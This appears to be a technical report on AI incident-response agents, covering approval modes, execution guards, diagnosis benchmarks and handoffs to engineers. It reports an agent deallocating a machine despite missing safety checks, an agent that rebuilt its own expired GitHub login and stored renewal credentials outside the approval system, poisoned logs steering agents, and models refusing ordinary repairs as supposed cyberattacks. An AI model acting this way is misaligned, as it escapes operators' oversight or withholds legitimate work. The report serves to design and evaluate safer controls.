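The defaults need checking because they differ. According to the June guide, a new agent starts in Review mode, but incident response plans (which set out how the agent handles a class of incidents) and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode. The agent's general setting applies only where a plan or task has no mode of its own. An administrator could see "Review" on the agent's settings page while the agent, following one of its plans, restarts production servers without asking for approval. The same guide recommends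 Review mode for production incidents, even though plans default to Autonomous.

A new agent has only read access, so at first it has to ask before changing anything, even under an Autonomous plan. The risk is that once someone grants write permission, perhaps months later and for an unrelated reason, the agent could make changes without asking. In August, Microsoft wrote that every change to production requires human approval, which doesn't match the June defaults. Microsoft may have changed the defaults since then or may have been describing a stricter set-up, so a customer should check the mode of each plan and task before granting any write permission.

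In review mode, the approval buttons appear only for operations on Azure's own infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post to Microsoft's chat service Teams and query outside data sources without approval, guided by its own reasoning and the instructions in the response plan. It can also start workflows on GitHub. If one of those workflows deploys code, the agent could change production without anyone seeing an approval button. To control such actions, Microsoft offers hooks, which run a check before or after a tool call, and policies that restrict individual tools, but a team has to set these up itself.

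### Google: a separate execution service

Google's control program is called Actus, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how it handles a plan from AI Operator:

1. Actus offers the agent a list of permitted actions, such as diverting traffic or adding capacity.
2. The agent picks one, and Actus turns the request into a concrete plan with every parameter filled in.
3. Actus performs a *dry run*, which predicts what the plan would change without changing anything.
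4. It checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions under way at the same time.
5. If the agent has asked to act without approval but the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus sends the plan to an engineer.
6. Actus carries out the plan and keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether it worked.

The fifth step makes the agent's autonomy depend on the circumstances. Google's example is draining a cell, which means no longer sending traffic to one group of servers. This may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at a regional peak, when the remaining servers have little room for more work. Before draining a cell, Google's tools check that there is enough spare capacity and limit how fast such actions can happen, whether the request comes from an agent or a person.

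Permissions alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because the operation and the target are the same in both. AWS says its agent does something similar in its newer mitigation plans, checking whether each action is safe before running it and confirming afterwards that the problem is gone. Google's design goes further by separating the checks from the agent that proposed the action.

A dry run of the checkout fix could show that the plan changes one setting on the right service, but not whether the failures would stop, because that depends on whether the diagnosis is right. After acting, AI Operator waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert has not cleared.

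Google also gives its engineers an emergency stop, the "Red Button". It can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or revoke every agent's right to act without approval. Pausing an action halfway can cause problems. If a change has reached six of twelve servers, the service runs with two different settings, and someone has to decide whether to finish the change or reverse it.

A small company can't build Actus, but it doesn't need to if the agent will perform only one operation. The shop's engineers could write a short script that switches off connection reuse for the checkout service. The script would accept only an incident number, confirm that the incident is open, record the old value and make the change. The agent would be allowed to request the script but not edit it, and the script would run only after an engineer approved it. A poisoned log could still lead the agent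 to request the script at the wrong time, but it couldn't make the request run a different command.

### Judging the operation, the target and the evidence

One failure in Microsoft's August account shows why permission to perform an operation isn't enough. Azure SRE Agent had instructions to deallocate virtual machines (shut them down and release their hardware) once five safety checks had passed. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it shut the machine down after recalling a similar situation in which deallocating had been safe.

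The agent had permission to run the command. An approval step would have given an engineer the chance to notice the missing checks, but the approval policy didn't cover the path the command took. Requiring approval for every change on every path would close this gap, but engineers would then have to approve many trivial changes too.

Microsoft therefore proposes judging each action by the operation, the target and the evidence. Restarting a machine is less drastic than deallocating it. A disposable test machine matters less than one that production depends on, and a host that several checks found unresponsive is a better candidate for a restart than one whose checks never ran. A separate guard, outside the agent's reasoning, would score each proposed action on all three. Low-risk actions with current evidence would go ahead, while actions on critical targets or with weak evidence would need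 a person's approval.

For the checkout service, the guard might let the agent switch off connection reuse on a test copy without asking for approval. In production, it would send the same operation to the on-call engineer for approval. If the agent couldn't read the failure rate, the guard would block the action even on the test copy.

Microsoft was still building this guard in August and called it the least settled part of its design. The operation and the target are easier to judge than the evidence, because a fixed list can sort them in advance. A guard that reads only the agent's summary will accept a false explanation as readily as the agent did, and the telemetry attacks described earlier produced well-documented false explanations. The guard should therefore fetch the key measurements itself.

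On 1 December, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will stay within the customer's rules about what it may do. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) presents it as a way to avoid constant human approval. How useful the proof is depends on the rules. A rule that all five safety checks must have passed in the last ten minutes would have stopped the agent from deallocating Microsoft's virtual machine, provided the rule received the real results of the checks, but a rule allowing the agent to deallocate machines in a certain group would not have. Neither rule could establish that the agent had found the right cause.

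### What an approval request must show

A person deciding whether to approve an action often reads only the request. AWS's agent shows the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it. Microsoft gives an example with more evidence, in which the agent proposes to restart a service at 3:47 a.m. The agent cites memory use that is at 94% and has been climbing since 1:30, the lack of recent deployments, and a similar problem that a restart solved in January. After approval, memory use falls to 42% and the agent reports the incident as resolved.

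An engineer could reasonably approve this request, but it should describe the restart as a mitigation. Memory that climbs steadily and drops after a restart will probably climb again, and the earlier occurrence in January makes that more likely, so the agent should leave the underlying problem open. The request also doesn't mention that customers may notice the restart, whereas another of Microsoft's examples includes a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime.

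For the checkout failures, a full request might look like this.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Operation | Change connection reuse from on to off |
| Target | Checkout service in production, release 412, all 12 servers |
| Evidence | Failures rose from 0.2% to 4% at 02:51, four minutes after the release, and occur on reused connections (links to the graph and the raw logs) |
| Missing evidence | The agent could not read the database's own log |
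| Expected result | Failures fall below 1% within five minutes |
| Possible harm | The service will open up to 500 new connections a minute, which the database can handle at its current limit |
| How to undo it | Switch connection reuse back on |
| Kind of remedy | Mitigation; the defective library remains in use |
| Origin | Automatic alert, with no request from a person |
| Rights | Temporary, for this setting only |
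| Valid until | 03:13, or until the release, the setting or the database's connection limit changes |

The request should list any missing evidence, because otherwise an agent can make a gap look like a passed check. The links let the engineer look at the data directly instead of relying on the agent's summary.

The program that carries out the operation should fill in the operation and target in the approval request. If the agent writes these details, it might describe a restart but send a different command. The request should also come through a channel that the agent can't imitate. In an early test of Azure SRE Agent, the agent's access to GitHub expired while it was preparing a pull request. It read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new credentials, including one for renewing its access, in its own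 files. The researcher had helped grant this access, but not through the system that was supposed to control it.

An approval button can also permit more than the operation shown on the screen. AWS's technical reference *ApprovalAction* gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as example button labels. A broader approval reduces later interruptions, but the on-call engineer needs to know exactly what else it permits. A team that wants to allow only one operation should tell its engineers to use the exact approval.

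### Who may approve, and for how long

Glean, a company that sells search software for businesses, has published a demonstration of an on-call assistant in which only the on-call engineer and the owner of the affected service may approve an action. If anyone else tries, the program blocks and records the attempt. The program also rejects any action that isn't on its list of allowed actions before a person sees it. In one recorded example, the agent proposes an immediate rollback of production, which is not on the list, so no approval button appears.

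The actions in this demonstration are simulated, and the program accepts whatever name the approver gives without checking it. A real system has to verify the approver's identity. Otherwise the agent, or anyone who can send a request, could approve an action under the engineer's name.

Azure limits approval to people with the agent's Administrator role. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* recommends this role for managers, cloud administrators and incident commanders, and the lesser Standard User role for first responders, so the person who answers an alert at night may be unable to approve the fix. The team could wake an administrator every time, or give its on-call engineers the Administrator role, which also lets them change the agent's settings and delete it. Glean's rule suits a night shift better because it bases the right to approve on the shift and the service.

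Standard Users can request actions and create scheduled tasks. If new tasks still start in Autonomous mode, as they did in June, a Standard User might be able to schedule an operation that they aren't allowed to approve. A customer can check this with a test account and a harmless operation.

The person who requests an action may also approve it. With AWS's agent, for example, an operator can ask for a change and then accept the agent's proposal without a second person reviewing it. For a restart, this is no worse than letting the operator do it by hand. The team should require someone else's approval for changes that are hard to reverse.

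An approval also needs a time limit. In Glean's demonstration, a request expires if nobody responds. The program then disables the buttons, leaves the system unchanged and notifies the next person in line. In AWS's system, each decision carries the identifier of a paused operation, so an approval can't apply to another one. However, the decision has no field for an expiry time, so a customer should test how long a paused request stays valid.

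A time limit alone is not enough, because the system can change while the request is waiting. Suppose the agent asks at 02:58 to switch off connection reuse. At 03:05, another engineer, who suspects a different cause, lowers the number of connections the database accepts. The on-call engineer, unaware of this, approves the agent's request at 03:10. The checkout service then opens a new connection for each request it handles, exceeds the new limit, and fails for many more customers than before.

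Microsoft recommends asking of any agent whether an operation reliably stops being autonomous when its evidence is missing, stale or ambiguous. The same reasoning applies to an approval, because the engineer approved an operation on the system as the request described it. The program that executes the change can record the release number, the setting's value and the database's limit when it sends the request, then check them again just before it acts. If any has changed, the approval lapses and the agent has to investigate again.

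Measurements such as the failure rate change every minute, so a rule that cancels the approval at every change could cancel it before the action runs. It is better to set a range within which the approval stays valid, for example that more than 1% of requests are still failing. If the failures have stopped by themselves, the service no longer needs the fix.

An approval should work only once. If the connection drops just after the agent sends a command, the agent may receive no confirmation that the command ran and may send it again. Repeating a command that switches a setting off does no harm, but repeating one that adds four servers adds eight in total. A command that sets the total number of servers is therefore safer to approve than one that adds servers.

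## Investigating an alert and checking the diagnosis

An approval gate can ensure that the agent performs exactly the operation an engineer approved, but not that the operation addresses the real fault. That depends on the investigation, which the on-call engineer usually hasn't watched and may have only a couple of minutes to judge.

### From a burst of alerts to a cause

At 02:53, six minutes after release 412 went out, the shop's monitoring program sends four alerts. One is for the checkout service, which is failing on more than 1% of requests. Two are for errors in the website and the mobile app when customers press "buy", and the fourth is for low disk space on a server that stores product photos.

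The agent first groups the alerts. The website and the app both call the checkout service, so one fault there would explain three of the four alerts. The photo server isn't involved in purchases, and its disk has been filling up for a week. If the agent put all four alerts in one group, it would look for a cause that also explains the full disk, and would probably choose a wrong one.

Next the agent chooses the time window. The alert came at 02:53, but the failures began at 02:51, and the window has to start well before that to include a healthy period. The agent takes everything from 02:20 onwards, plus the same hours of the previous night. If errors also rose at 02:51 that night, a nightly job would be a more likely cause than the release.

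Then the agent lists what changed shortly before 02:51. Release 412 went out at 02:47, and the database's nightly backup started at 02:45. The backup ran without trouble the night before, which makes it a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out, because the database may have grown since then.

The agent now has two possible causes, and it adds a network fault as a third because that could also break connections. For each cause, it works out what the data should look like if that cause is right, then runs a query to check.

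| Hypothesis | What the data should show | What the agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout reuses connections that the database has already closed | Failures occur on connections that have been idle | 133 of 140 failures were on connections idle for more than 60 seconds |
| The backup is overloading the database | Queries are slow, and the stock service, which uses the same database, has trouble too | Query times are normal and the stock service is healthy |
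| The network is losing data between some servers and the database | Failures cluster on a few servers | All 12 servers fail at about the same rate |

The 140 failures come from seven minutes at 500 requests a minute, with 4% failing. Seven of them don't fit the pattern, which is the number that the usual failure rate of 0.2% would produce. The agent also has to look at the 3,360 requests that succeeded. None of them used a connection idle for more than a minute, and the database's settings show that it closes connections after 60 seconds. If half of the successful requests had used such connections, the first row of the table would be much weaker evidence.

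A search of the logs for "connection error" would have returned many results whichever of the three hypotheses was correct, so it couldn't have helped the agent choose between them. Agents that collect everything first and interpret it afterwards are prone to this mistake. Shan and Ratchford, in *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, give an example from Datadog, which sells monitoring software. An early version of its agent made 12 queries about a delay in a message system. One query found the cause, but others found alarming errors in a different service, and when the model summarised all 12 results together, it identified the wrong cause. The newer version ties each query to a hypothesis and investigates further only where the evidence supports that hypothesis.

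Finally, the agent reports what it hasn't verified. It couldn't read the database's log, so it hasn't seen a record of the database closing these connections. It also hasn't switched the setting off, so it can't confirm that the failures would stop.

### Deciding which alerts to escalate

Most alerts aren't worth this much work, so many teams have the agent sort them first and escalate only those that seem to need a person.

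Suppose the shop gets 200 alerts in a month, and 20 of them are real incidents. The agent escalates 18 of the real incidents, but also 18 of the 180 harmless alerts.

| | Escalated | Not escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless alerts | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

Engineers now look at 36 alerts instead of 200, and half of those are real. The agent escalates 18 of the 20 real incidents, or 90%, and misses two. A vendor could also say that it sorts 90% of alerts correctly, since it escalates 18 real incidents and dismisses 162 harmless alerts. But an agent that never escalated anything would also score 90%, because 180 of the 200 alerts are harmless. The figures to ask for are the share of real incidents that the agent escalates and the share of its escalations that are real.

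The second figure depends heavily on what share of the alerts are harmless. If the shop had 1,800 harmless alerts and the agent still escalated a tenth of them, engineers would get 180 false escalations along with the 18 real ones. Only one escalation in 11 would be real, though the agent would be no worse. A trial at a company with few harmless alerts is therefore a poor guide to how the same agent will do at a company with many.

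An engineer who checks a random 20 of the 164 alerts that the agent didn't escalate has only about a 23% chance of catching at least one of the two missed incidents. A better way to find them is to take every incident that customers or colleagues reported independently and look up what the agent did with the alerts from that time.

Written rules for escalation can fail as well. Anthropic keeps its agent's criteria in a text file. Under its sample rule, the agent pages the engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment window, and otherwise only logs the problem. This is sensible for a system in which deployments often cause a few minutes of errors. But the checkout failures began four minutes after a release. If the shop counted 02:47 as part of a deployment window, the agent would not page the engineer, even though 4% of purchases were failing.

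Benchmarks hardly test whether an agent can tell if an alert reflects a real fault, because nearly all of them present the agent with one. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 benchmarks for operations agents, and only one, ORCA-bench, fully includes cases where the right answer is to change nothing.

### Anthropic's on-call agent

Anthropic's agent starts work when the company's build-and-test systems raise an alert, a member of the team sends it a message, or any employee opens an incident through an internal page.

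A coordinating agent then starts several subordinate agents, each investigating one dependency or source of information. The sources include metrics, logs, code, the state of the servers and the chat channels of other incidents. The subordinates work in parallel and report to the coordinator, which combines their findings into a situation report in the team's chat channel. Engineers can use that channel to add a hypothesis or redirect the search while it is running.

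Dividing the work among subagents saves time, and it probably also helps the coordinator, which reads short findings instead of thousands of log lines. The weak point is combining those findings. Datadog's early agent had the right answer among its 12 results but lost it when combining them, so a team that copies Anthropic's design should keep the subagents' findings where an engineer can read them.

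The agents follow written procedures, with a reference file for each class of bug. The file for one class is 617 lines long. Sachin Malhotra, the engineer who built the system, investigated an incident of that class step by step with the agent, then had it write down the procedure. The files are kept in a code repository, so colleagues can review changes to them.

The agent also keeps a log of lessons, which it reads at the start of every new investigation. After each incident it records what happened, the cause, the fix and anything worth remembering. If a pattern turns up often enough, the team moves it into the written procedures. One entry is about Malhotra, who drew a conclusion from a configuration file before looking at the metrics. The agent's lesson was to query the data first, because a configuration shows only what could go wrong.

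Starting from recent incidents helps when the same fault returns, but it can mislead the agent when a different fault looks similar. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Cloud-OpsBench* by giving three models records of three successful past investigations with similar symptoms. On a demonstration shop with 11 services, the models' average share of correct diagnoses rose from 70% to 79%. On a train-ticket system with 41 services, the average fell from 58% to 56%, and one model's share fell from 63% to 55%. The agent should therefore treat a lesson from the log as one more hypothesis to test. Anthropic's agent writes its log entries automatically, so the log, like any agent memory, can also carry a mistake into later investigations.

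Anthropic reports a median time of 14 minutes from the opening of an incident to the agent's first analysis. In the quickest cases, the agent identifies the root cause within four minutes. In one case, about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. The agent traced this to a feature flag (a switch that turns a piece of code on or off) that someone had turned on that morning, and said the change was safe to revert.

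Anthropic doesn't give an accuracy rate for the agent. It reports that the agent wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one, which shows that the team uses it, but acknowledges that the agent doesn't always get it right the first time. Anthropic also doesn't say how long a first analysis took before the agent existed. Fourteen minutes is a long wait for some faults. The checkout service would fail on 266 more requests than usual in that time, so if a release has just gone out, it makes sense to consider reverting it before the analysis arrives.

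### Google's measurements of time to mitigation

Google has measured whether an agent's diagnosis helps the engineer who receives it. When someone declares an incident, the agent searches live monitoring data, logs, written procedures and similar past incidents, then gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and steps for verifying it.

The 10% cut in average time to mitigation mentioned earlier comes from an A/B test of this system, in which only some incidents got the suggestion. The gain is modest, but the test design is sound, and the result already includes any time engineers lost on wrong suggestions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many incidents the test covered or how uncertain the result is.

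The paper also reports a much larger reduction, about 44%, for a second tool called Investigation Dashboards. This tool runs over a hundred small diagnostic programs, written by different product teams, and builds a page of evidence for each incident. The figure applies only to "supported incidents", and the paper doesn't describe a comparison group. Product teams may have written the programs mainly for faults they already understood. Engineers can also start a remedy from the dashboard, so part of the saving may come from acting faster rather than from better diagnosis. The 44% is therefore weaker evidence than the 10%. Datadog's claim that its agent cuts time to resolution by "up to 95%" is weaker still, because it describes only the best case.

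None of these figures measure how often the diagnosis was right. For example, an engineer who reverts release 412 because of its timing will restore the checkout service even if the agent wrongly blamed the backup.

Google tests its agents for correctness every night on recent incidents. A proposed mitigation counts as correct only if it matches the exact details, such as the program and version to roll back. On-call engineers supply the correct answers as part of their normal work. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, the system suggests what fixed it, and the engineer accepts or corrects the suggestion.

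This strictness matters because a vague or wrong answer can read much like a right one. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of public incident reports from five cloud services and compared the models' answers with what the engineers had written. The models tended to suggest generic mitigations. Tran and colleagues also warn that an answer can score well because its wording resembles the engineers', even if it names the wrong cause.

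Google hasn't published its nightly scores. A small team can measure its agent's accuracy with a spreadsheet that lists the agent's first diagnosis for each incident next to the cause the team finally agreed on.

### How often agents find the cause

Published accuracy rates come mostly from benchmarks, in which researchers break a test system on purpose and therefore know the right answer. The rates vary widely, partly because the benchmarks define success differently.

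Wang and colleagues caused 754 faults of 57 types in the demonstration shop and the train-ticket system. They recorded how each system responded to 12 diagnostic tools, then replayed the recordings so that every model investigated the same incidents. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. The 11 models averaged 59% on the shop and 49% on the ticket system, and the best reached 78% and 68%.

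These averages combine very different results for easy and hard faults. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 88% of the easy faults on the ticket system, such as a program that can't start because a file is missing. It diagnosed none of the hard ones, where an overloaded processor or a slow network affected many services that otherwise looked healthy. The best model diagnosed 29% of these. An engineer should therefore be much more sceptical of a diagnosis when a system is slow than when it reports a clear error.

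Replayed recordings can't show whether a remedy would work, so *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on live test systems with 90 problems. Some problems had several faults at once, and the tests included harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. Depending on the agent and model, agents diagnosed the problem correctly in 38.1% to 72.6% of cases and mitigated it in 40.4% to 78.5%. An agent can restore service without fully explaining the failure, as the checkout revert shows. When there were several faults, agents tended to find one and stop.

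Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a successful repair. ITBench, another live benchmark, counts an incident as mitigated when its alert clears. At the shop, raising the alert's limit to 5% would clear the alert without fixing anything. Fu and colleagues set a stricter test, with 20 problems that run in realistic copies of a shop, a business management system and a chat service. After the agent finishes, they send traffic for another three minutes, restart the service or trigger the fault again, and check that the agent hasn't damaged data or changed anything it shouldn't have. The best agent they tested in autumn 2026 passed 64.3% of the time. A few runs failed because the model treated an ordinary repair as a cyberattack and refused to help, even after three retries.

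| Study | Setting | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 754 replayed faults | Right component and type of fault | Best model 78% on one system, 68% on the other |
| Clark and colleagues, diagnosis | 90 live problems | Correct explanation, as judged by a model with a checklist | 38.1% to 72.6% |
| Clark and colleagues, mitigation | The same 90 problems | Fault gone and system healthy | 40.4% to 78.5% |
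| Fu and colleagues | 20 live problems | Service recovers, and the repair is safe and lasts | Best agent 64.3% |

The results in the first three rows come from models of early 2026 or before, and current models would probably do better. But all the test systems are far smaller and tidier than most companies' production systems, which would tend to make agents do worse in production than in these tests. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a suitable remedy. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which agents chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

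### Right answers without enough evidence

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the agents had gathered the evidence for their answers. For each fault, they listed the facts an investigator would need to establish, about three on average, and looked at whether the agent had seen them before it answered. They allowed for different ways of finding these facts.

GPT-5 gave the right answer on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all cases on the shop and 29.4% on the ticket system. Since it was right 68% of the time on each, nearly half of its correct diagnoses lacked full support. To check that the list of facts wasn't too demanding, the researchers read 100 such investigations from three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed between explanations it hadn't ruled out. In the other five, it had established the cause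 in a valid way that the list didn't cover.

Experienced engineers also name a cause from an error message they recognise, and they are usually right. That may be good enough for a quick mitigation, but it causes trouble when someone has to write the fix. In one case, an agent correctly reported that a login service was using the wrong port (a numbered address on a machine) to reach its database. It had confirmed that port 34001 didn't respond, but it never checked which port the database was using. An engineer who accepted this diagnosis would not know that the right port was 3306.

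An agent can also misdiagnose a problem after gathering the evidence it needs. In 21.7% of the shop cases, Qwen3-14B, a small model, had all the required facts and still gave the wrong answer.

The program that runs the model affects how often the agent is right and how complete its evidence is. When Wang and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.1 in a simple loop on the ticket system, it was right in 55% of cases and had complete evidence in 38%. The same model running in Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents, was right in 67% and had complete evidence in 81%, but used about 60% more text. Another coding program, OpenCode, did worse than Codex on both measures and used far more text.

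### Common errors in failed investigations

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at where investigations go wrong. They collected 5,000 investigations of 500 faults in the train-ticket system, using nine agent designs, and mapped how each fault had spread from service to service. With the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, the designs named the right service in 42.6% to 79.6% of cases. The best were general-purpose agents that could keep asking new questions as evidence came in. All five designs built specifically to find root causes did worse. Switching one of the better designs to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its score from 79.2% to 90%.

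With Sonnet, failed investigations took 38 rounds of queries on average, while successful ones took about 31. If an agent is still searching long after it normally finishes, it may well fail, and the engineer should consider taking over.

Lu and colleagues then read all 154 failed investigations by that one design and sorted the errors. Most investigations contained several.

| Error | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus | How it might look at the shop |
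|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% | The agent blames errors that occur every night |
| Link between two services not tested | 54% | 68% | It says the database made checkout fail without looking at a request between them |
| Silence taken for health | 30% | 44% | It clears a service that has crashed and stopped writing logs |
| Loudest signal blamed | 42% | 33% | It blames the website, which reports the most errors |
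| Data misread | 86% | 62% | It confuses the service that sent a request with the one that received it |
| First idea kept despite contrary evidence | 28% | 35% | It still blames the backup after finding normal query times |

The percentages refer to failed investigations only, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) found some of the same errors in 48,000 runs with six open models, most of them older and much weaker. When an agent settled on one idea too early or didn't change its mind after contrary evidence, it was at least 45% less likely to be right. This is a correlation, and hard cases may cause both the error and the wrong answer. The models also often did better without traces, which were long and noisy and distracted them from rarer but more useful signals.

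Some of these errors are easy to reduce. Lu and colleagues added two checks to existing agents. One shows the agent what data is available before its first query. The other has it review its plan at the start and test its conclusion against the evidence at the end. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for an agent that had been right only 3.5% of the time. In a more careful test on 400 incidents, repeated five times, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, and the agent used nearly twice as much text. But the checks did not measurably reduce misread data. The agent looked in more places but still had trouble understanding what it found, and an engineer's own look at the data is most useful for catching these misreadings.

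### Checking a diagnosis before accepting it

An engineer who has just woken up can't repeat the whole investigation but can do a few quick checks. Each one catches an error that these studies found in real runs.

- Open the graph and see whether it includes a healthy period. The proposed cause has to come before the first failure, so a setting that changed at 02:55 can't explain failures that began at 02:51.
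- Look at the cases that didn't fail. If requests with the suspected problem also succeed, something is missing from the explanation.
- Find the strongest rival explanation and the query that ruled it out. If the query would have given the same result either way, it ruled out nothing.
- Check what an empty result means. The service may be healthy, or it may have stopped reporting, or the agent may have asked for the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues saw agents test a connection on the wrong port and then treat the failure as a symptom of the incident.
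- Ask whether the blamed service caused the errors or merely reported them.
- See who could have written the key piece of evidence. A log line that explains the fault and recommends a repair may have come from an attacker, as in the experiments on manipulated telemetry.

How thoroughly an engineer should check the diagnosis depends on what they plan to do next. Reverting the checkout setting needs little proof, and if the failures continue, the engineer will know within minutes that the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. Before moving 40 services to a new library, the team needs to know that the old one is defective. An engineer can test this on a copy of the checkout service by opening a connection, leaving it idle for 61 seconds and sending a request.

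## Handing the findings to an engineer or a coding agent

An engineer can make these checks only if the agent hands over its evidence along with its conclusion. A *handoff* transfers the whole incident, unlike an approval request, which covers a single operation. Whoever accepts it has to know what has happened so far and becomes responsible for what happens next.

### A usable handoff and a useless one

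The agent finishes investigating the checkout failures at 02:58. It might send this message, with links where the brackets are:

> **Checkout is failing on 4% of requests, about 20 a minute instead of one, and 140 requests have failed since 02:51.** A database backup started at 02:45, release 412 switched on connection reuse at 02:47, failures rose at 02:51, and the alert fired at 02:53. Checkout is probably sending requests over connections that the database has already closed. The database closes connections after 60 idle seconds [settings], and 133 of the 140 failed requests used connections idle for longer than that, while none of the 3,360 successful requests did [logs]. The agent rejected the backup as the cause because query times are normal and the stock service is healthy [graph], and a network fault because all 12 servers fail at about the same rate [graph]. The pattern fits well,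 but nobody has tested it by switching the setting off. The agent could not read the database's log, and it cannot see whether any customers paid for failed orders. It proposes switching connection reuse off now [approval request] and merging the revert before the next release [pull request]. If this works, failures should fall below 1% within five minutes, then return to 0.2%. The change can be undone by switching connection reuse back on. Karen Doyle, on call for checkout, will be the owner once she accepts. If she hasn't accepted by 03:03, the agent will page her deputy.

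Another agent might reach the same diagnosis and send this:

> Intermittent database connection problems are making checkout worse for customers. Logs, metrics and traces strongly indicate that a recent configuration change is the root cause. I recommend reverting the change and monitoring closely. My confidence is 95%.

The diagnosis is right, but Doyle can't act on it. She doesn't know which change to revert, how many customers are affected or when to conclude that the revert has failed. If she notices that a backup started at 02:45, she will investigate it, because she can't tell from the message that the agent already ruled it out.

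An agent's reasons for rejecting some hypotheses also help an engineer judge the one that remains. In an example from AWS, its agent considers three causes of slow checkouts. It rejects a configuration change because the change affected only logging, and the payment service because it slowed down after the checkout did. It then attributes the slowdown to the database connection pool, which was at 94% of capacity. But slow requests hold their connections for longer, so a nearly full pool could be a symptom of the slowdown. An engineer who sees the reasoning can ask whether the pool filled up before or after checkouts became slow.

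Stating what the agent has tested and what it hasn't is more useful than giving its confidence as a percentage or a label. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a read-only agent whose early version let the model rate its own confidence. The ratings varied between runs of the same scenario, so Senja and colleagues replaced them with a label set by a fixed rule. The label depends on how many of the agent's data requests succeeded and how many kinds of background material, such as runbooks and past incidents, it found. They then tested the agent on ten faults they had caused deliberately. Under the rule, the two diagnoses that reviewers judged only partly correct would both get the top label, "Very High". The three investigations with failed requests would get only "High", though all three diagnoses were fully correct. Ten cases are too few to show a trend, but the label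 clearly measures how smoothly the data collection went.

The diagnosis and the proposed action should also be separate, so that an engineer can accept one and reject the other. Senja and colleagues interviewed six on-call engineers, who all used the agent's diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned its fixes. In one test, the agent correctly found that a program's image (the packaged copy that servers download) didn't exist, but told the engineer to look for it in the wrong registry. Four of the six engineers found the agent's messages too dense to read during an incident and wanted a summary at the top that they could read in ten seconds.

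AWS's agent takes 90 seconds to three minutes to write a mitigation plan once the investigation is complete. Under the plan, the engineer records the current state and confirms that the fault is still there before the change.

### When the agent must escalate

Google's AI Operator immediately hands the incident to an engineer if it can't find the cause or if the situation falls outside its safe limits. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that it also posts its full investigation history, so the engineer doesn't have to start over.

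| Situation | Example at the shop | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | It can't read the database's connection metrics | Names the missing source and what it would have shown |
| Conflicting evidence | Half of the successful requests also used idle connections | Reports both findings without choosing a cause |
| Outside its remit | The remedy is a database setting that another team controls | Pages that team and tells the checkout engineer |
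| No reply | Nobody accepts the incident within five minutes | Pages the next person and leaves production alone |

Missing data is the hardest of these to detect, because an agent may not identify the gap itself. In Senja and colleagues' system, a program rejects the agent's report if it lacks the minimum evidence for that type of alert. For an alert about software that keeps crashing, the agent must have read both the software's state and its logs. The final message also states why the investigation ended, so an engineer can tell whether it finished or reached its limit on data requests.

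One engineer described an incident in which the agent correctly reported that a server couldn't download an image. A clean-up rule in the image registry had deleted the image, but the agent had no access to the registry's settings, and nothing in its message suggested that the explanation was incomplete. The agent should therefore state in the handoff where its investigation stopped because it couldn't read the next system.

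Some incidents cross team boundaries. AWS lets each team keep its own agent, with its own data and access limits. That agent can escalate to a lead agent when the evidence points outside the team. The lead agent coordinates the investigation without merging the teams' access.

The time limit for a reply should depend on the harm. Failing checkouts justify a limit of five minutes, while the photo server's slowly filling disk can wait until morning. The agent should keep paging until a named person accepts the incident. Posting a message in a channel isn't enough, since everyone there may assume someone else has taken it.

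### How a confident summary influences the engineer

Doyle sees the agent's explanation before forming her own. People tend to give too much weight to the first information they receive, which psychologists call *anchoring*. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

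The clearest experiments come from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger and pulled the experts' estimates more strongly toward the AI's.

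Training in AI use doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. Because the errors affected only half of the group's cases, the effect on those cases was probably larger than the averages suggest.

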